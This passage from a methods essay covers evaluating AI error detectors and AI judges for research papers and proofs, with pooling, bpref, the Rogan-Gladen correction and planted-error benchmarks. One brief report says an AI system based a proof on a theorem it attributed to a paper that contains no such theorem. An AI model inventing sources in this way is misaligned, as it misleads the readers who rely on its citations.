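Experts can also list the errors before anyone runs the detector. If they find every error, the tester can score any number of detectors without further judging. Barkallah and colleagues argue that the error list for FirstProofGradingBench, a small set of refereed proofs, is complete, so a tester can count false flags and measure precision directly. Their block-by-block checker reached 77% precision and 66% recall on this set.

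The benchmark began with the 39 solutions from First Proof's second batch. Barkallah's team dropped one of the four AI systems on the First Proof team's advice, because its proofs contained so many errors. They kept 13 proofs that all the referees considered seriously flawed and three that all of them considered essentially flawless. GPT-5.5 then combined the referees' comments into a list of 24 distinct errors, each with an exact quotation from the proof and a description of the fault.

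The list may well be incomplete. Abouzaid and colleagues asked referees for a verdict on each solution, with most weight on correctness, and for comments on its novelty, exposition and citations. They don't mention asking referees to list every error. A referee who has found one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its proof of a geometry result on an equivalent theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper, but that paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed this, so they had little reason to look for smaller mistakes.

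Agreement between referees on the verdict does not help much here, because two people can both reject a proof while each overlooks a different error. A top-rated solution can also have faults. All three referees called one solution, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, essentially flawless, but they also noted that some of its notation was undefined. A detector that reported this would be marked as having made a false positive, although some definitions of an error would include undefined notation.

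The benchmark's small size makes the completeness claim easy to test. The reported precision and recall imply that the checker found about 16 of the 24 errors and raised about five unmatched flags:

$$0.66\times 24 \approx 16 \qquad\qquad \frac{16}{16+5} \approx 76\%$$

If specialists judged those five flags and found all of them right, precision would be 100%. Barkallah's team do not report such a check. They did examine eight flags that the AI judge had matched to a listed error, and they disagreed with two of the matches. If a quarter of all 16 matches were wrong, only 12 of the 21 flags would be correctly matched, and apparent precision would fall to 57%. A sample of eight is far too small to establish that rate, but it shows that the 77% could also be too high. Sampling error alone puts an interval of about 55% to 89% around a result of 16 correct out of 21.

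The referees' list is probably still much closer to complete than a list of admitted errors, because several specialists examined each proof to judge whether it was correct. The 77% is a reasonable rough estimate, but the team would need verdicts on the unmatched flags to call it a direct measurement.

### Sharing verdicts between detectors

When several detectors read the same papers, judging each one's flags separately means judging many of them twice. Search engine evaluators have long avoided this by *pooling*. In the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations, many teams run their systems on the same queries. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) defines the pool for a query as the documents that at least one system ranked near the top. Assessors judge each of these once, and everything outside the pool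 counts as irrelevant. *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) reports that a typical TREC collection had about 800,000 documents and a pool of 1,000 to 2,000 documents per query, so assessors read at most about 0.25% of the collection for each query.

A tester can pool error detectors by gathering all their flags and merging the ones that describe the same fault. Experts judge each distinct flag once, and the verdict applies to every detector that raised it. In the invented example, detector B raises all 500 of detector A's flags and 1,000 more, so the pool contains 1,500 flags instead of 2,000. The reduction can be larger with more systems. Nelson and colleagues pooled the results of 11 search systems on four datasets and needed 66% fewer judgments than separate evaluations would have required. Detectors may overlap less than search engines do, particularly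 if they specialize in different kinds of mistake.

If the pool is too big to judge in full, the tester can sample it at random, drawing separately from flags that only one detector raised and flags that several raised. Judging only each detector's most confident flags is risky. In a TREC experiment on very large collections, Soboroff (2007) had assessors judge a shallow pool of top results and then a random sample of further documents. The search systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool.

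**Detectors added later.** A pool can understate the precision of a detector that did not contribute to it. Suppose the experts have judged only A's flags when the tester adds B. B's 1,500 flags include A's 500, of which an estimated 270 are right, and 15 others that match admitted errors. Nobody has judged the remaining 985. If the tester counts them all as false, B's precision is 285/1,500, or 19%, compared with 54% for A.

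Suppose that experts judge 100 of the 985 unmatched flags and confirm 30. About 296 of the 985 are then right, and B's precision is 39%. Of B's 1,000 extra flags, about 31% are right, with an interval of about 23% to 39%. This is above the 18% break-even point, so the extra flags are worth reading. Dividing by an admission rate of 15% had led to the opposite conclusion because it relied on the assumption that B was no better at finding unadmitted errors than admitted ones.

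The penalty also occurs with real systems. Nelson's team grouped their search systems into six families and treated any document found by only one family as irrelevant. The affected systems' scores for the quality of their top ten results fell by up to 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 220 pairwise comparisons between systems, 19 were reversed. Eighteen of those were on two of the four datasets, so the size of the problem depends a lot on how much the systems' results overlap.

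Nelson's remedy is to judge every new document whenever a system is added, and to reuse the old verdicts for the rest. This is practical because the judge is an AI model, GPT-4.1. With human experts, judging a random sample of the new detector's unjudged flags is more realistic.

Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) point out in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* that if a collection grows while the number of judged documents stays the same, the judged share shrinks until it is no longer safe to assume that unjudged documents are irrelevant. The same problem would arise if new detectors flagged more real, previously unseen mistakes per paper while experts judged the same number of flags.

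### Scores that allow for unjudged flags

Search researchers have also developed measures that don't treat unjudged items as wrong. These measures apply to ranked lists, so a detector has to order its flags by confidence. The usual measure for such lists is *average precision*. For each real error, the tester calculates precision among the flags from the top of the list down to the one that identifies the error. A missed error scores zero. The tester then averages these values over all real errors.

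Buckley and Voorhees proposed *bpref*, which uses only the items that someone has judged. For $R$ known real errors,

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1-\frac{\text{number of judged false flags ranked above } r}{R}\right)$$

The sum runs over the real errors that the detector found, and only the first $R$ judged false flags count. Suppose a paper has four known errors and a detector finds three of them. Its seven flags, from most to least confident, are real, unjudged, false, real, unjudged, real and false. The first real flag scores 1, and the other two score 0.75 because one judged false flag ranks above them. Bpref is 2.5/4, or 0.63. Average precision would be 0.50 if the tester counted the two unjudged flags as false.

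The measure is coarse when $R$ is one or two, which is common in papers with admitted errors. For this case, Buckley and Voorhees suggest a variant that uses up to $R + 10$ judged false flags and divides by $R + 10$.

In a test of bpref on three TREC collections, more and more of the judgments were discarded at random, until only 1% remained. The rankings of search systems changed less under bpref than under the standard measures.

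Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, went further and estimated average precision itself from a random sample of the pool. For a real flag at rank $k$, their estimate of precision at that point is

$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{d}{k}\times\frac{\text{judged real flags above rank } k}{\text{all judged flags above rank } k}$$

where $d$ is the number of flags above rank $k$ that belong to the pool. (A small adjustment avoids dividing by zero when nobody has judged any of them.) Suppose that a real flag is tenth in the list, that all nine flags above it are in the pool, and that experts have judged three of the nine and confirmed two. The estimate is 1/10 + 9/10 × 2/3, or 70%.

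Yilmaz and Aslam compared both measures with the average precision that they got from the full set of judgments in one TREC collection:

| Judgments kept | Typical error, bpref | Typical error, inferred | Ranking agreement, bpref | Ranking agreement, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **10%** | 0.148 | 0.027 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| **5%** | 0.197 | 0.046 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

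Kendall's tau measures ranking agreement, and is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. Inferred average precision comes much closer to the true score than bpref does, although the comparison is a little unfair because bpref was not designed to estimate that score. Inferred average precision and bpref rank systems about equally well.

Neither measure solves the problem for a benchmark that has only admitted errors. Such a benchmark contains no judged false flags, so bpref gives full credit for every error the detector finds and equals recall. Both research teams also removed judgments at random, whereas admitted errors are far from a random sample.

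Detectors tested after the pool is built remain a problem too. Inferred average precision counts any flag outside the pool as wrong. If four of the nine flags in the last example were outside the pool, the estimate would drop from 70% to 43%, however good those four flags were. Bpref errs in the other direction because it ignores unjudged flags. A new detector could raise many false alarms that nobody has judged without lowering its score. A tester who only needs precision is better off with a weighted random sample.

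### Checking whether a pool is fair to new detectors

Before reusing a pool of judged flags to score a new detector, a tester can treat each detector already in the pool as if it were new. The tester removes the verdicts on flags that only that detector raised, counts those flags as false, and scores the detector again. If scores and rankings hardly change, the pool is probably fair to similar new detectors. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) describes this as a traditional test of whether a search collection is reusable.

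Closely related detectors, such as two that run on the same language model with different instructions, should be left out together. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) reports that in a test of search across languages, removing one system at a time barely changed the ranking, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.99. But systems from one team are often near copies, so most of what one finds is also in the others' results. Removing whole teams lowered agreement to 0.98 for the quality of the top 20 results and 0.95 for recall among the top 1,000.

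In the invented example, leaving detector A out of the pool changes nothing, because B raised every flag that A did. Leaving B out cuts B's measured precision from 39% to 19%, so a pool built from A alone would be unfair to a detector like B.

Passing the test does not guarantee fairness. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* warns that such tests use only the systems available when the collection was built, so they can miss problems that a new kind of system would reveal. If every detector in the pool only reads text, the test cannot show whether the pool would be fair to a detector that reruns a paper's code.

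A simpler safeguard is to count the new detector's unjudged flags before trusting its score. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) uses this count for search systems, along with the number of unjudged items that people later find relevant. If 20 of a new detector's 500 flags are unjudged, they can change its precision by at most 4 percentage points, but 300 unjudged flags can change it by up to 60, so experts need to judge a sample of them before the score is trusted.

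## Measuring and correcting the adjudicators' mistakes

The 54% estimate of true precision assumes every expert verdict is correct. But experts accept some false flags, which makes a detector look better than it is, and reject some real ones, which makes it look worse. A tester therefore needs two numbers for any judge, human or AI. *Sensitivity* is the share of real flags the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of false flags the judge rejects.

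### Why experts misjudge flags

Adjudicators sometimes lack the specialist knowledge to judge a flag. In First Proof's second batch, one AI-written solution cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. All three referees recommended rejection, but Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate. If a detector had flagged it, a mathematician from another field might have dismissed the flag.

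Adjudicators are usually short of time too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The scientists spent 469 hours, or about seven minutes per verdict, including the time to read the paper. Haste can lead adjudicators to confirm errors that aren't there, as well as to miss real ones. One First Proof referee objected to an unclear step in a solution, but further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a textbook formula.

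A detector's flag also comes with a fluent argument, and a judge who reads the argument first may look for reasons to agree with it. Seeing someone else's verdict can have the same effect. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that recommend products and films, acknowledges that its labelling form biased annotators towards the AI judge's verdict by showing it to them.

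Some adjudicators also have a stake in the answer. Authors rarely concede that a critic has undermined their main claims, as the Hardwicke sample showed. Developers have the opposite incentive when they judge their own detector, as Bianchi and colleagues did. Internal reviews can also miss many mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI proof checker, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the papers' main conclusions still held.

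An adjudicator with a stake in the verdict can still be right. One First Proof referee, who had evidently written a paper that several AI solutions followed closely, correctly complained that one of the solutions did not cite it.

### How often experts agree

A second judge reveals some of these mistakes. Each First Proof solution had two or three referees, who rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. They could ask each other to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. According to the published summaries, the referees made the same recommendation for at least 21 of the 39 solutions and openly disagreed on two.

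In the milder split, one referee called a solution essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions, but both thought the mathematics was correct. The other split was over a solution that relied on a key "fact" supposedly taken from the literature. One of the citations for it covered only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the statement was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution. They all saw the same gap but disagreed about how serious it was, so a tester who had asked only whether the gap was real would have recorded full agreement.

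Agreement was probably easier here than it would be for subtle flags, because some solutions were attempted proofs of false statements. For the third batch, in October 2026, the organizers reported correctness on a scale from -1 to 1 and counted 0.5 or more as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this threshold counts solutions with minor, fixable errors as correct, and advises against pooling the two batches.

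The study by Kim and colleagues is closer to flag adjudication because the experts judged individual criticisms. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged the same 908 criticisms, and the two verdicts on correctness agreed 85.8% of the time. For the 340 criticisms written by AI, they agreed 87.6% of the time. The published statistics imply roughly the following breakdown, if the disagreements went both ways equally often:

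| AI-written criticisms | Second expert accepts | Second expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First expert accepts** | 273 | 21 |
| **First expert rejects** | 21 | 25 |

When one expert rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it in only 25 of 46 cases, or 54%. The high overall agreement comes mostly from criticisms that both experts accepted. The tie-breaking rule also affects the AI reviewers' precision, which is 80% if both experts have to accept a criticism and 93% if one is enough.

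Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge accepted the same share of items but chose them at random. Each expert accepted about 86.5% of the AI-written criticisms, so $A_e$ is 0.865² + 0.135², or 76.6%, and kappa is 0.47. For all 908 criticisms, kappa is only 0.28, because the experts almost never both rejected a criticism written by a person.

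Kappa can be close to zero even when judges agree on most items. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), which presents a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the items and agreed on 90.4%. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is -0.01. The paper therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which models chance agreement differently and comes to 0.89. Kim's team prefer AC1 for the same reason and report 0.82 for correctness. However, *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by the statisticians Vach and Gerke that, because of this difference, AC1 is not a direct substitute for kappa.

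The low kappa is useful information when raters are judging flags. The *BanTMedQA* figures imply that when one rater objected to an item, the other also objected only about one time in 25. If a tester relied on such raters to weed out false flags, 90% agreement would not be reassuring. Publishing the full two-by-two table avoids the argument over which measure to use.

A high kappa does not show that the judges are right. Suppose that 43% of the 92 unmatched flags in the invented example are real, and that two judges each accept 90% of real flags and reject 80% of false ones. If their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm about 34 flags, both reject 34 and split on 24. Each judge confirms 46, agreement is 74% and kappa is 0.48. Now suppose that the judges always accept the same false flags, perhaps because both are reading the same faulty PDF conversion. Agreement rises to 92%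 and kappa to 0.85, but each judge is wrong as often as before.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a similar case, an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed the error, ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three more times without noticing a problem. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. GPT-6 Pro and the reviewers that missed this error were all OpenAI products, so the three clean reviews were weaker evidence than they seemed.

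### Safeguards during judging

At least two people should judge each flag and record their verdicts before they discuss it. They should preferably have different backgrounds, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The tester also has to decide in advance how to handle flags on which the judges disagree. With the two independent judges above, 37% of flags count as real if both must confirm and 63% if one is enough, and neither figure is the true 43%. Barkallah and colleagues instead kept only proofs on which the referees' ratings agreed, which makes their labels more trustworthy but leaves out the proofs that experts found hardest to judge.

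The tester can measure the judges' accuracy directly by hiding *control flags*, which are already known to be real or false, among the others. Real ones can come from planted errors or from admitted errors that the judges are unlikely to have heard of. False ones are harder to find, because a flag that nobody has confirmed may still be right.

One solution is to create mistakes deliberately. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for *CRJudgeBench*, a benchmark of code-review comments. They judged 829 comments that people had written on popular Python projects and found only 65 to be technically wrong. They then created 370 more wrong comments by altering correct ones. They negated 130 (changing "These imports are not used" to "These imports are used"), swapped the name of a function or other code element in 88, and attached 152 to the wrong place in the code. Three experts checked that each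 altered comment was wrong.

Altered flags may be easier or harder to reject than a detector's natural false alarms. If they are easier, using them overstates how reliably the judges reject false alarms. Natural false alarms that someone later refuted beyond doubt are better controls, but they take time to collect.

Judges also need a way to say that they cannot decide, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* includes an "ambiguous" verdict for this purpose. Results can then be reported as a range, which is more honest than forcing judges to guess. In the invented example, if eight of the 46 flags that the experts rejected were really undecidable, the confirmation rate would be between 50% and 59%, and true precision would be between 54% and 62% before any correction for the judges' mistakes.

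The original author can sometimes settle a case with facts that the paper leaves out, such as how a solution was prepared or which version of a dataset was used. An author's concession is strong evidence because it goes against the author's interest. A bare denial is weak evidence, so the tester should ask for a specific reason and have the judges consider it before they give the final verdict. If the tester asks only about confirmed flags, appeals can only lower the detector's measured precision, so the tester should also ask about some of the rejected ones.

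### Correcting for known error rates

Once control flags have given the judges' sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening corrects the confirmation rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation for AI judges, and it is the same for people. Let $\theta$ be the share of judged flags that are real, $s_e$ the sensitivity and $s_p$ the specificity. The judges confirm a flag either because it is real and they accept it, or because it is false and they accept it by mistake. The confirmation rate $a$ is therefore

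$$a = s_e\,\theta + (1-s_p)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{a + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

In the invented example, experts confirmed half of the sampled flags. If they accept 90% of real flags and reject 80% of false ones, then

$$\theta = \frac{0.5+0.8-1}{0.9+0.8-1} = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 43\% \qquad\qquad \text{true precision} \approx \frac{40 + 0.43\times 460}{500} \approx 47\%$$

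About 197 of the 460 unmatched flags are then real. If the experts judged all 460, they would accept 177 of the real ones and 53 of the 263 false ones, for a total of 230 confirmations, all of which the uncorrected estimate counted as real. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only if two thirds of the flags are real. If the share is lower, the experts confirm more flags than are real, which makes the detector look more accurate than it is.

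The result is very sensitive to specificity:

| Invented numbers: false flags rejected | Unmatched flags that are real | True precision |
|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 53% | 57% |
| **80%** | 43% | 47% |
| **65%** | 27% | 33% |
| **50%** | 0% | 8% |

In the last row, the judges accept half of all false flags, so they would confirm 50% of the unmatched flags if every one were false.

The correction widens the margin of error. With 50 real and 50 false controls, the margin on true precision grows from 8 to about 16 points, and the resulting range of roughly 31% to 63% is still above the 18% break-even point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the controls, and a method for choosing how many of each kind to use. In this example, an extra false control narrows the margin more than an extra real one, and the best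 split of 100 would be about 64 false and 36 real.

Kim's team used the correction on an AI judge that decided whether two reviewers had raised the same criticism. The judge assessed 65,704 pairs. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity was 96.8%. After correction, two human reviewers' criticisms matched about 3% of the time. At those error rates, the uncorrected figure would be about 6%, so even a judge that correctly classifies about 97% of non-matching pairs can double a low match rate.

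The formula is unreliable when the judge is poor or there are few controls. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the denominator $s_e + s_p - 1$ measures how well the judge separates real from false, and that the estimate becomes unstable when this denominator is small. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also requires the judge to do better than guessing. In the recommender audit, one dataset had only three labelled examples of the rarer kind for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

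*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a more complete failure, in which an AI judge screened conversations with automated transaction agents and found no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. When the confirmation rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less whatever the error rates are. The paper also warns against applying error rates measured on one kind of unit to another. If the controls are whole papers and the flags concern single equations, the correction will be wrong.

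### Estimating error rates without control flags

If nobody knows the true status of any flag, the pattern of agreement between judges still contains some information about their error rates. *Latent-class models* extract it by treating each flag's true status as a hidden variable. One pair of judges is not enough, however. The 34 joint confirmations, 34 joint rejections and 24 splits described earlier fit each of these possibilities equally well:

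| Invented numbers: real flags accepted | False flags rejected | Unmatched flags that are real | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 80% | 43% | 47% |
| **85%** | 85% | 50% | 54% |
| **80%** | 90% | 57% | 61% |

In general there are five unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the share of flags that are real. The table of verdicts has four cells, but they have to add up to the total, so only three are independent.

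Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to get around this with two groups that have different shares of real flags, such as flags about proofs and flags about tables. Two groups give six facts for six unknowns, because the second group adds only one unknown, its own share of real flags. This works if the judges have the same error rates in both groups, which is questionable when proofs are harder to judge than tables. It also takes a lot of data. If 20% of proof flags and 60% of table flags were real, it would take roughly a thousand judged flags to distinguish the first row above from the second.

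With three or more judges, one group of flags is enough to estimate the judges' error rates. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 starts by provisionally accepting the majority verdict on each flag and uses those verdicts to estimate how often each judge errs. It then recalculates the probability that each flag is real, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

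In their basic form, both methods assume that the judges' mistakes are independent, given whether the flag is real or false. If one judge wrongly accepts a false flag, the others are assumed to be no more likely to accept it than any other false flag. This assumption fails when a faulty PDF conversion misleads several judges, or when a flag is wrong for a reason only a few specialists know. The calculation then counts the shared mistake as evidence that the flag is real, so the wrong answer looks more certain as more judges share the mistake.

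AI judges may be especially prone to sharing the same mistakes. Kim's team found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. The team measured the criticisms reviewers raised, not their verdicts on other reviewers' flags, but the result suggests that different models assess papers in similar ways. A few dozen control flags therefore usually help more than adding similar judges to the panel.

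### Rechecking only the disagreements

Medical researchers had a related problem in the 1990s, when laboratories evaluated new DNA-based tests for chlamydia. The standard method, growing the bacteria from a swab, missed many infections, so a new test that detected them appeared to give false positives. Many laboratories used a third test to recheck only the samples on which the first two disagreed, and then revised the scores. The statistician Alula Hadgu and others criticised this practice, called *discrepant analysis*, because it is biased in favour of the new test.

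The same thing happens when a tester compares flags with admitted errors and rechecks only the unmatched flags. Rechecking can only raise the score, because it can turn false alarms into successes but not the reverse. Suppose that all 460 unmatched flags are false. Judges who wrongly accept 20% of false flags would confirm 92 of them, and the detector's precision would appear to be 132/500, or 26%, which is above the 18% break-even point. The true figure is 8%. The Rogan-Gladen correction removes this bias, because it accounts for the fact that these judges would confirm 20% of flags even if none were real.

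Recall is distorted more. The detector found 40% of the 100 admitted errors. If the tester adds 230 confirmed flags, the detector has found 270 of 330 known errors, or 82%. Recall rises only because the detector had already found every added error, and nobody looked for errors it had missed. If authors admit 15% of their errors, the papers contain about 667 errors, and the 270 that the detector found are still only about 40% of them.

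To avoid the bias, the judges also have to recheck some of the agreements. The most useful step is to mix a random sample of matched flags with the unmatched ones, without telling the judges which is which. The judges can then catch flags that name the right lemma for the wrong reason. The genuine matches also serve as real control flags, although admitted errors may be easier to recognize than others, which would make the judges' sensitivity look too high.

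To measure recall, experts also have to search a random sample of papers or passages without seeing the detector's flags. A panel of experts needs a similar check, because if the third expert rules only on flags where the first two disagree, the mistakes those two share will never be found. The third expert should therefore also review some of the flags on which they agreed.

### AI models as adjudicators

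Few teams can pay experts to judge thousands of flags, so many use AI models instead. Pan and colleagues tested how well models judge code-review comments, using 229 sound comments and 130 unsound ones. Each model could search the project's code before deciding. The team trained its own judge, Sentinel, for this task.

| Judge | Sound comments accepted | Unsound comments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Sentinel** | 98.7% | 37.7% |
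| **GLM-5.3** | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| **Kimi K3** | 98.7% | 19.2% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 98.7% | 11.5% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 97.4% | 9.2% |

GLM-5.3, the strongest model without special training, was right about 70% of the comments, only slightly more than the 64% it would have scored by accepting every one. The scoring was also generous, because Pan's team gave credit when a model noticed and correctly repaired the error in a comment, even if it then accepted the repaired version.

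In the invented example, a judge with GLM-5.3's error rates would confirm about 403 of the 460 unmatched flags and estimate the detector's precision at 89%, when it is really 47%. If every unmatched flag were false, the judge would still confirm 364 of them and estimate precision at 81%. The Rogan-Gladen correction helps little with such a judge because its denominator is only 0.19, so an error of one percentage point in the confirmation rate becomes an error of about five points in the corrected rate.

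These error rates may not carry over to other tasks. Most of the unsound comments in CRJudgeBench are altered versions of sound ones, and a comment moved to the wrong file is an unusual kind of false alarm. Newer models may also do better. But a lenient judge makes every detector look better than it is, so testers who use an AI judge on unmatched flags should measure its specificity on their own kind of flag before relying on its verdicts.

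AI verdicts can still be useful if people check a random sample of them. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the AI judge's confirmation rate on all the flags and adjusts it by the average difference between human and AI verdicts on the sample. Suppose that an AI judge confirms 250 of the 460 unmatched flags, and that people have judged a random 92 of them:

| Invented numbers | People confirm | People reject |
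|---|---|---|
| **AI confirms** | 42 | 8 |
| **AI rejects** | 4 | 38 |

The AI judge confirms 50 of these 92 flags and people confirm 46, so it overcounts by four in 92. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{250}{460} + \frac{46-50}{92} = 54.3\% - 4.3\% = 50\%$$

The estimate of true precision is again 54%, but its margin of error shrinks from 8 to 6 points. To get the same margin without the AI judge, people would have to judge about 150 flags instead of 92.

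A poor AI judge does not bias this estimate, because the human sample measures its mistakes. It can make the estimate noisier, however. A refinement called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the Rogan-Gladen correction, deals with this by giving the AI verdicts a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{A}_{\text{all}} - \bar{A}_{\text{sample}})$$

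Here $\bar{Y}$ is the human confirmation rate on the sample, and $\bar{A}_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar{A}_{\text{sample}}$ are the AI judge's rates on all flags and on the sample. With $\lambda$ = 1 the formula is the calculation above, and with $\lambda$ = 0 it doesn't use the AI verdicts. The method uses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate least noisy. For a judge as lenient as GLM-5.3, $\lambda$ would be small, and the AI verdicts would add almost nothing.

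With the Rogan-Gladen correction, a tester can measure an AI judge's error rates once and reuse them for other detectors. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every detector's flags, and a new detector with more persuasive false alarms would make that false. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need this assumption, but it requires a new human-labelled sample for each detector.

It also assumes the human verdicts are correct. If the people in the sample accept 90% of real flags and reject 80% of false ones, their 50% confirmation rate needs correcting to 43%, which brings the estimate of the detector's true precision back down to 47%.

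## Measuring missed errors with planted faults and overlapping detectors

Checking whether a detector's flags are correct does not show how many mistakes it missed. To measure that without having experts search whole papers, a tester can insert mistakes at known places and count how many the detector reports. The tester has the full list of planted errors, so the detector's recall on them does not depend on what authors admit.

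The list of planted errors is not enough to calculate precision, because the host paper also has natural errors. Suppose a tester plants one error in each of the 100 papers in the invented example. Detector A raises its original 500 flags again, plus 50 new ones that each correctly describe a different planted error. Its recall on planted errors is 50%. If only planted errors count as real, its precision is 50/550, or 9%. But the experts' verdicts implied that 270 of the original 500 flags were right, so its true precision is 320/550, or 58%.

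Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, scored AI reviewers by the same method that gives the 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts (code, tutorials and talk scripts) and planted five errors in each. Song then ran 900 reviews under ten set-ups, whose measured precision ranged from 21% to 35%. Song acknowledges in an appendix that correctly reporting an error that was already in the text counts as a false positive. Reviewers from other developers raised 1,995 flags that matched no planted error. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 9.4% of these to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge, such as the claim that a recent tool does not exist, but nobody checked the rest by hand. Unreviewed AI-written texts could easily contain many natural errors, so the study's precision figures are weak evidence of how often the reviewers were right.

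*SciReview* (2026), a benchmark in which specialists plant conceptual errors in research texts, includes an even stricter score that gives a run zero if it contains a single false positive. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the planted errors on average but scored only 10% under this rule, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. Unless someone checks whether the extra flags are real errors, a model could find every planted error, report one real mistake that the specialist had overlooked, and score zero.

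Some studies do not report precision. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, measure only recall and leave comments on unaltered passages for experts to judge in future work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* also omits precision but publishes the number of comments. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments on ten papers and caught 66 of the 100 planted errors. With high reasoning effort, it made 512 comments and caught 71 errors, so more comments did not mean higher recall here.

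### Judging the flags on clean copies

A tester can better estimate precision by also running the detector on a *clean copy*, the version of the paper without planted errors. Each flag there is either false or about a natural error, and the tester has to determine which. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues used AI judges and mechanical checks for this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*.

The team took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all newer than the training data of the models under test. They made a clean copy of each paper and three flawed copies. Each flawed copy had one error of each of four types, and the severity varied from copy to copy. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, which left 357 planted errors. These are some of them:

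| Type | Subtle | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
| **Citations** | a quoted 14.3% becomes 16.5% | a cited upper bound becomes a lower bound |
| **Numbers** | a count of 47,279 becomes 47,269 | 14 galaxies become 140 in the abstract |
| **Mathematics** | a coefficient of 2 becomes 4 | a mass is added to terms without units |
| **General** | "effect" becomes "affect" | the abstract contradicts the results |

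A "clear" level between these included edits such as replacing a sum sign with a product sign. AI models proposed the edits, and a program accepted an edit only if the altered paper still compiled and the replaced text occurred exactly once. These checks catch clumsy edits but do not prove that an edit is an error.

Three AI judges decided by majority whether each review had caught each planted error. A team member made the same decisions for one randomly chosen paper without seeing the panel's, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a detection that the human rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

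The team compared twelve reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, which retrieves cited papers and checks mathematics and numbers with software. They also tried a short checklist as an extra set of instructions. This selection shows how much the results vary:

| | Planted errors found, astrophysics | Planted errors found, machine learning | Flags clearly false, astrophysics | Flags clearly false, machine learning |
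|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skepthical** | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| **GPT-5.5, long instructions** | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| **GPT-5.5, short checklist** | 68.9% | 76.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| **GPT-5.5, one sentence** | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| **Claude Code, long instructions** | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence** | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Two small open models trained on peer reviews found less than 3% of the errors in either field and had the highest false-positive rates. Blatant errors were usually easier to find than subtle ones. In the machine-learning papers, for instance, the capable systems found 22% of subtle citation errors and 52% of blatant ones. General errors were an exception because the subtle ones were mostly typos. The systems found 71% of the subtle general errors but only 45% of the "clear" ones, which included references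 to evidence not in the paper.

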